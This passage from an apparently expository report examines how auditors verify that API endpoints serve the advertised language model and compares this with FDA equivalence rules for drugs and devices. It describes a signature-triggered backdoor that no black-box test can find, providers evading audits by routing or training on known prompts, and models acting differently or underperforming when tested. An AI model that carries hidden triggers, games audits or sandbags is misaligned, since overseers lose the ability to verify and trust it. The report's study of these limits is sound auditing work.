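The auditor first chooses some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collects about ten completions of each from the local weights and ten from the endpoint, using the same sampling settings for both. Because sampling is random, the completions vary from one run to the next even if the models are identical.

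The next step is to choose a distance between the two samples. Gao and colleagues score the similarity of two completions of the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The distance is then

D = (average similarity within the local sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples).

If the models are the same, two completions should be about as similar whether they come from the same sample or different ones, and D should be close to zero. Suppose two completions match at an average of 12 positions within the local sample, 13 within the endpoint's sample and 11.5 between the two samples. Then D = 12 + 13 − 2 × 11.5 = 2.

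To test whether a distance of 2 is surprisingly large, the auditor draws both samples from the local weights, computes D, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only 8 of those distances are 2 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the endpoint serves the reference model.

With ten completions per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, where power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected that models had been fine-tuned on computer code by using their completions of Wikipedia passages, which suggests that even narrow training tends to change a model's output on unrelated text.

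Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, and 11 of the 31 did. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. Liang disclosed that he had co-founded Together AI, one of the providers whose endpoints passed. The results are now out of date because providers have replaced both the models and much of the software that ran them.

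The distance between two samples is also a weak indicator of which differences matter. On a coding test, it explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints.

### Newer tests and their errors

A dishonest provider could recognise an auditor's repeated prompts and send only those to the real model. To avoid this, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send the endpoint many ordinary-looking prompts, once each, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. For each prompt, they rank the endpoint's response by how predictable its words are, typically against 100 responses from the local model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks across all the prompts should be evenly spread.

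Honest providers choose their own temperature (a setting for how random the output is), discourage repetition to different degrees and sometimes add a default system prompt. A test that treats any departure from one reference setting as fraud will wrongly flag many of them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, recalibrated earlier tests to allow for 16 to 18 legitimate settings. Their adapted versions of the tests by Gao's and Zhu's teams then had no power to detect a provider that answered a tenth of 200 requests with a closely related model.

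Their own test scores how surprising each response is to the claimed model. If s is the surprise of a token (minus the logarithm of its probability), H its expected value and σ² its variance, the score for a whole response is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ².

The auditor picks the temperature at which these z-scores average roughly zero, which accounts for most of the legitimate variation. A response from another model tends to remain surprising at any temperature, so the auditor counts the responses with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

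The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that seemed to serve the advertised model. The table gives the chance of detecting a provider that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B but sends 10% of 200 requests to something else.

| Substitute | Responses of up to 30 tokens | Responses of up to 400 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
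| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The test is good at detecting a crude swap but poor at distinguishing a model from its previous version. The harder task is much closer to what an auditor faces when checking whether a certified model has been quietly updated.

Other tests compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, which requires no access to the weights. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send a single letter and record the probabilities of the reply's first token. Across many small modifications to five models, the area under the curve (the chance that the test scores a changed model above an unchanged one) was 0.915, against 0.670 for Gao's test. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $146. But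 only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get around this by using prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates, and a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. If nothing has changed and each token is equally likely, the chance that ten new replies all start with the same token is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.2%, compared with 100% after a change that breaks the tie. In practice, they combined three replies to each of five prompts, which gave an area under the curve of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year.

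A study of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A user who kept requesting the old name would have received answers from a differently built model.

*KBF* (2026) reports the best record so far. Its method detected all 155 substitutions tested and rejected none of the 16 endpoints that served the right model. With only 16 controls, though, a false alarm rate as high as 17% would still be consistent with that result, if the controls were independent.

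### Why a pass is weak evidence

All of these tests are designed to detect a difference, so a pass, like any non-significant result, doesn't show that there is none. An auditor can't easily fix this by setting an equivalence margin, because nobody knows how large a distance between two samples of text corresponds to a material loss of safety.

The value of a pass depends on which model the provider might have substituted. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a provider is sending a tenth of its requests to the previous release. Ignoring false alarms, a pass lowers that chance to 6.9% if the test has 33% power. If the test has no power, as with the long responses from the developer's platform, the chance stays at 10%. The same pass would almost rule out DeepSeek as the substitute.

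Rare substitution is even harder to detect. For short Qwen responses, Mei and colleagues flag an endpoint only when more than 7 of the 200 responses are unusually surprising. A provider that swapped the model on 1% of requests would affect about two of the 200 responses, so it would nearly always pass.

The audits can also miss compression. All eight endpoints that served 4-bit weights passed at least 98% of the audits with short responses, although some 4-bit copies of other models refuse far fewer harmful requests than their originals. A provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of the audits with short responses and 99% of those with long ones, though its endpoint may have been running the right weights. These failures are a useful warning if the certificate covers the system prompt, but they aren't evidence of a different model.

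The choice of prompts also limits what a pass can show. Wikipedia passages and everyday conversations don't directly test how a model handles requests about nerve agents. The fine-tuning result suggests that a broad change will often show up on these prompts anyway, but a provider could alter only a filter that acts on dangerous requests, which would leave responses to ordinary text the same.

The most sensitive tests have the opposite weakness of flagging changes that would rarely affect safety. For example, the two tests by Chauvin's teams can often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Failing such a test is a good reason to repeat the relevant safety tests, but a weak reason to withdraw a certificate immediately.

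### A limit that more testing cannot remove

Better prompts and larger samples help against careless or greedy providers, but no amount of black-box testing is enough against a sufficiently skilled adversary. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a hidden trigger to any machine learning model so that no efficient black-box test can find it.

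The scheme uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In general terms, the altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives whatever output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that nobody can do this in a feasible time.

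More precisely, let f be the original model and f′ the altered one. For every efficient test T that only submits inputs and reads outputs,

|Pr[T accepts f] − Pr[T accepts f′]| ≤ ε,

where ε becomes negligible as the key gets longer. The two models can pass every practical equivalence test at any margin and still differ completely on inputs that the attacker can generate at will.

Reading the weights and code may reveal such a check, so this result alone supports white-box access. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for certain learning algorithms based on random features, an attacker who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor that stays hidden from someone with the weights and the training data. They did not prove this for the way developers train large language models.

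Testing model B is still informative. The proof concerns someone who deliberately builds in a cryptographic lock, and there is no reason to expect one from ordinary distillation, fine-tuning or rounding. If B fails to refuse in a language that was rare in its training data, a tester can find the failure by trying that language. Testers may still miss accidental differences that are rare or that nobody thought to look for, but better coverage reduces that risk.

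The limit matters most when the auditor has reason to distrust whoever trained or modified the model. Matching outputs then can't replace evidence about who had access to the training process and what they did. Ordinary users would be unlikely to set off a signature-based trigger by accident, so the danger comes from someone who holds the key.

### Attestation and fingerprinting

Hardware can identify a model more reliably than samples of its text can. A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor that even the computer's operating system can't read or alter. In remote attestation, the processor signs a report on what is running in that region, and an outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's records, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains.

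For a language model, the protected software computes a hash of the weights at startup. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), signed records then tie each answer to that hash, the input and the system prompt. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to certificates. The hardware runs the audit and signs a statement linking the model's hash, the audit code and the result. When the provider later loads a model to serve users, the hardware compares that model's hash with the one in the statement and stops if they differ. An agent may need several such checks, and *KNOX* (2026) verifies separate hashes for the models that plan, act and judge compliance with the rules.

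Behavioural fingerprinting means recognising a model from its answers, as the statistical tests do. The two approaches differ in almost every practical way.

| | Hardware attestation | Behavioural fingerprinting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a successful check shows | The measured weights and software produced this answer | The answers resemble the reference on the prompts used |
| Whom the auditor must trust | The chip maker, the people who manage the keys and the independence of the verifier | Whoever supplied the reference weights or answers |
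| What it costs | Suitable hardware, engineering work and key management for the provider, and possibly slower responses | Usually less than a dollar per audit, plus some local computing |
| What can defeat it | Control of the whole attestation system, or a component that nobody measured | Training the model to match on known prompts, or routing those prompts elsewhere |

Attestation changes what has to be trusted but does not remove the need for trust, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) acknowledges. Many systems also attest only to how the computer started up. Unless the measurement includes the weights, a computer with a valid report could be running any model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a further advantage of the hardware, which is that an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or revealing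 the test questions to the developer.

*DiFR* (2025) proposes an intermediate check in which the provider and verifier share the random seed used for sampling. The verifier can then compare individual tokens with those the claimed model should have produced. This is much more informative than comparing distributions, but it again needs the provider's cooperation. Cryptographic proofs of a computation would remove the need to trust a chip maker, though one method cited by Gao and colleagues in 2024 took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

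Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulatory decisions, where the provider may have a reason to hide a change, and fingerprinting for continuous monitoring and research. They also suggest keeping some of the fingerprinting prompts secret and replacing them regularly. If an endpoint still matches on the public prompts but not on the secret ones, the provider may have adapted to the test.

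Attestation can establish which model a user has reached, but it can't show that two models are equally safe. The hash of a harmless altered copy looks as different from the original's as the hash of a dangerous one. This limit applies to one version of the design in *Attestable Audits*, where the hardware compresses a model, audits the compressed copy and lets the provider deploy the full one. The signatures can prove that the copy came from the full model, but someone has to compare the two to test whether the copy's audit is a good approximation for the full model.

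## Drugs and devices made by a different method

Regulators of medical products routinely judge whether a product made by a different method is close enough to one already tested. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for copies of chemical drugs, copies of biological medicines, and new versions of medical devices.

### Generic drugs

A company that develops a new drug must show in clinical trials that the drug works and is acceptably safe. After the patents expire, other companies can sell generic versions with the same active molecule. These companies may use different factories, chemical steps and inactive ingredients, such as the binder that holds a tablet together. A generic maker doesn't have to repeat the trials, but it usually has to show bioequivalence, which US law defines as no significant difference in the rate and extent of absorption at the same dose under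 similar conditions.

FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the usual study. Healthy volunteers take one dose of each product in random order, far enough apart for the first dose to leave the body. Researchers take 12 to 18 blood samples after each dose and plot the drug's concentration over time. The peak reflects how fast the body absorbed the drug, and the area under the curve reflects how much it absorbed. Because each volunteer takes both products, differences between people largely cancel out, much as differences between questions do when two models answer the same ones.

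For both measures, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for a ratio, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. The interval is approximately

R × exp(± t s √(2/n)),

where R is the observed ratio, n is the number of volunteers, s measures how much one person's exposure varies between doses (on a logarithmic scale), and t is a statistical multiplier that allows for the small sample. Suppose a study has 24 volunteers whose exposure varies by about 20% between doses. Then s is 0.198 and t is 1.72.

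The whole interval has to fall within the limits, not only the average, which people often overlook, according to Pharmacy Times. If average exposure to the generic is 95% of exposure to the original, the interval runs from 86.1% to 104.8%, so the generic passes. If the average is 88%, the interval runs from 79.8% to 97.1%, so the generic fails, although 88% is within the limits. In a study of this size, the observed ratio would have to be between about 88% and 113% for the generic to pass.

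The second product could pass in a larger study. With 48 volunteers and the same average of 88%, the interval would run from 82.2% to 94.2%. This would show that the generic delivers less of the drug, but by an amount within the limits.

The generic maker can skip the clinical trials because the original trials already showed what the molecule does at the approved doses. A swallowed drug usually reaches its target through the blood, so its effect depends on the molecule, the patient and the concentration over time. If a generic puts the same molecule into the blood at nearly the same rate and in nearly the same amount, it should have nearly the same effect. FDA reviews impurities and inactive ingredients separately. This reasoning doesn't work for drugs such as skin creams that act where the patient applies them, because blood levels may be a poor guide to their effect. For these drugs, FDA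 needs other evidence, which can include a comparative trial in patients.

Other rules make the comparison harder to manipulate. FDA chooses the reference product, normally the original drug, and every applicant must use it in the human study, so small differences can't add up from one generic to the next. Applicants must also submit every study they ran on the same formulation, including those that failed. Without this rule, a company whose product had a 20% chance of passing any one study could run five, with a 67% chance of passing at least one, and submit only a study that passed.

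FDA also uses differences in formulation to decide which extra conditions to test. Some drugs dissolve differently depending on stomach acid, and the original maker may have designed its tablet to compensate. If a generic has different acid-controlling ingredients and patients are likely to take it with an antacid drug, FDA generally wants a further study under those conditions, because the generic could match the original in the standard study but differ from it in this one.

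The limits depend on the drug. If a drug has a narrow therapeutic index, meaning small changes in exposure can cause serious harm or treatment failure, FDA uses a stricter analysis to adjust the limits. If exposure to a drug varies by 30% or more within the same person, FDA allows a method that can widen the limits. Patients taking such a drug already experience large swings from one dose to the next, so a modest difference between products matters less.

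### Biological medicines

Biological medicines include large proteins made by living cells, such as antibodies against cancer. The cells attach sugars to the protein and make other small changes, so each batch is a mixture of slightly different molecules. The mixture depends on the cells, their growing conditions and the purification steps. A rival manufacturer therefore can't show that its product is exactly the same molecule, the way it could with aspirin.

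The original maker also faces this problem whenever it changes its own process, for instance by moving to a larger tank. Under ICH Q5E, an international guideline from 2005, the maker must show that the products from before and after the change are comparable. This means they must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that any remaining differences won't make the medicine less safe or effective. If laboratory tests leave doubts, the maker may need further studies in animals or people.

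The original maker knows which step it changed and has records of many earlier batches. A rival usually has to buy the finished medicine, analyse it and develop its own cells and process. It then has to show biosimilarity, meaning that its product is highly similar to the original and has no clinically meaningful differences from it. The original maker and the rival differ in a similar way to A's developer and the company that made B from A's answers.

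To show biosimilarity, the rival manufacturer first compares the two proteins' structure, purity and biological activity in the laboratory. It then compares their levels in people's blood and checks whether its product provokes unwanted immune reactions. Traditionally, it would also run a comparative efficacy trial, giving patients one product or the other and comparing how well they respond.

In October 2025, FDA proposed dropping this trial in many cases. Goodwin's *New FDA Guidance Aims to Simplify the Biosimilar Approval Process* (2025) covers the draft guidance, which sets three conditions:

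- Both products come from clonal cell lines (populations of cells descended from a single cell), are highly purified and can be characterised well in the laboratory.
- Researchers generally understand how the original's measurable qualities relate to its clinical effect, and the laboratory comparison can test those qualities.
- A study of blood levels in people is feasible and clinically relevant.

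A product that acts locally may fail the last condition and still need an efficacy trial, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

FDA's stated reason, in *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025), is that laboratory comparison is generally more sensitive than an efficacy trial. A trial can easily miss a real difference between a copy and the original. Suppose the share of patients who respond is D/(D + K), where D is the effective dose and K is the dose at which half of patients respond. If D is 9K, 90% respond. A copy with 20% less potency has an effective dose of 7.2K, so 87.8% respond. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, while a good laboratory test could reveal the lost potency directly.

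The saving is considerable, because an efficacy trial takes one to three years and costs about $24 million. But the argument for dropping the trial depends on knowing which laboratory differences matter. PhRMA, which represents companies that develop original medicines, told FDA that its experience came mainly from well-understood antibodies and fusion proteins. *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that PhRMA wanted to keep the trials for some new, complex products, and said they might also be necessary where the mechanism is unknown or poorly characterised. Sandoz, which sells biosimilars, replied that efficacy trials are the least sensitive tool available and should be used only to answer specific questions left open by other evidence. Both have a commercial interest in the answer, but their positions are closer than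 they sound, because PhRMA's objection is strongest for the products that would have the most difficulty meeting the draft's own conditions.

In March 2026, FDA still listed the October draft guidance as "not for implementation", and it is unclear whether FDA has since finalised it. That month FDA also withdrew its 2015 guidance on biosimilarity, written when it had approved only one biosimilar application, and proposed cutting some studies of blood levels (Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026)). Practice already seems to have changed. *Regulatory Changes Boost Biosimilars Development* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, dates the change in US expectations to October 2025 and finds that companies are filing more applications without efficacy trials.

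FDA has been similarly cautious about manufacturing changes. Its advice on changes to biosimilars initially excluded "interchangeable" ones, which pharmacists may substitute for the original without consulting the prescriber, because FDA had little experience with them. In October 2026 it concluded the same principles were relevant to these products, according to Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes* (2026). In both cases, FDA relaxed its requirements after it had seen enough products to judge which differences mattered.

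### Medical devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k). The maker names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

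If one version of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans uses hand-written rules and another uses a neural network, FDA can compare how many strokes each misses and how often each raises false alarms. A third version that also started treatment on its own would raise new questions, and this comparison would no longer be enough. A new type of device with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The highest-risk devices normally need full premarket approval.

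A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next, so small changes can add up along the chain. A well-known failure is DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip that FDA cleared through 510(k) without a clinical trial. Its chain of predicates included dozens of earlier devices. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after many patients needed early replacement surgery.

AI devices have similar chains. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third descended directly from devices without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, and the researchers considered this a safety concern.

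*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer count. FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, 159 of them through 510(k), and 155 of those had an identifiable main predicate. The study counts 141 different predicates, 50 of them without AI. Fourteen predicates served more than one device, so each of those must have served exactly two. Three of those 14 had no AI, so 53 of the 155 devices, or 34%, relied mainly on a predicate without AI, nearly the same share as in the earlier study.

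There is little public evidence about how well these devices work. Only 49 of the 168 summaries reported both sensitivity (the share of real cases a device catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared by 2023. It found study details for 368 of them, and only six of those studies were randomised trials. These figures are a better measure of how much testing was disclosed than of how much was done, because the public summaries leave out most of what an application may contain, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

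Defenders of the 510(k) route reply that the comparison is only part of the review. The FDA can ask for laboratory tests, software tests and clinical data, and *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate also determines which special controls (requirements for that type of device) apply. They add that a full trial for every improvement would delay better devices and leave patients using older ones. In 2024, the median review took 151 days through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo. The predicates were also fairly recent, with a median age of 2.2 years, and Muehlematter's team found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

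These are good reasons not to require a new trial for every small change. The low number of recalls is less persuasive, because a doctor may never learn that software missed a tumour, whereas a broken hip implant is hard to ignore. Small differences between each device and its predicate can also add up over many generations. A clearance also supports a narrower claim than many users may assume. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI for heart scans, points out that clearance establishes equivalence to a predicate, not clinical benefit or agreement with other current devices.

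FDA can also agree to future changes to an AI device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker specifies the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results are acceptable. It can then make those changes without a new submission. This lets FDA judge the limits of a change before the maker knows whether its new version will meet them. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan.

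### What made the evidence sufficient

In all three systems, the FDA accepts performance evidence in place of full trials because it has some knowledge of how the product works, a measure related to the outcome, and a way to find problems after approval, though the strength of each varies.

| Product | Known mechanism | Validated measure | Surveillance after approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic drugs | Strong: the same molecule acts through the blood | Blood levels, with limits fixed in advance | Makers must report serious side effects |
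| Biosimilars | Strongest for well-studied proteins | Laboratory tests, blood levels and immune reactions | Makers must report serious side effects |
| 510(k) devices | Depends on the device, and can change with the technology | Tests chosen for each type of device | Makers must report serious injuries and malfunctions |

AI evaluation is weakest in its understanding of mechanism. No known quantity inside a language model works like a drug's concentration in the blood, such that two models with the same value would behave alike in every situation that matters. Lee and colleagues' relearning experiments showed that equal outputs don't guarantee this either. The closest AI case to a generic drug is one set of weights running behind two sets of safeguards. Models A and B are more like two biological medicines from different cell lines, but researchers know much less about which internal differences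 matter in models.

AI evaluators have plenty of measures and can give two models the same 10,000 prompts in an afternoon, while a bioequivalence study may have only 24 volunteers. But they have seldom shown that a given difference in a benchmark score corresponds to a given difference in real harm. AuditBench showed that they also can't assume a test works equally well on both models. FDA asks generic makers to show that their dissolution test, which measures how a tablet releases its drug, can detect changes that might affect performance. AI audits have no established equivalent, although evaluators can plant a known behaviour in a model and see whether they find it.

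Surveillance is the requirement that AI developers come closest to meeting, at least for hosted models. A provider can monitor requests as they arrive and replace a faulty model within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. No drug company can retrieve its tablets that quickly. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor or recall the copies. The European Code also removes some outside scrutiny after release when a model counts as similarly safe, while the maker of a generic drug must still report serious side effects. Surveillance works best for harms that first appear in small numbers, so it would be a poor safeguard against a model whose first serious failure helped someone start an epidemic.

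Even if AI evaluation had all three, the medical rules would not transfer directly. A model, unlike a tablet, can behave differently when it is being tested and score below its real ability. Some users will also keep looking for prompts that make a model dangerous, whereas patients rarely try to make their medicine dangerous.
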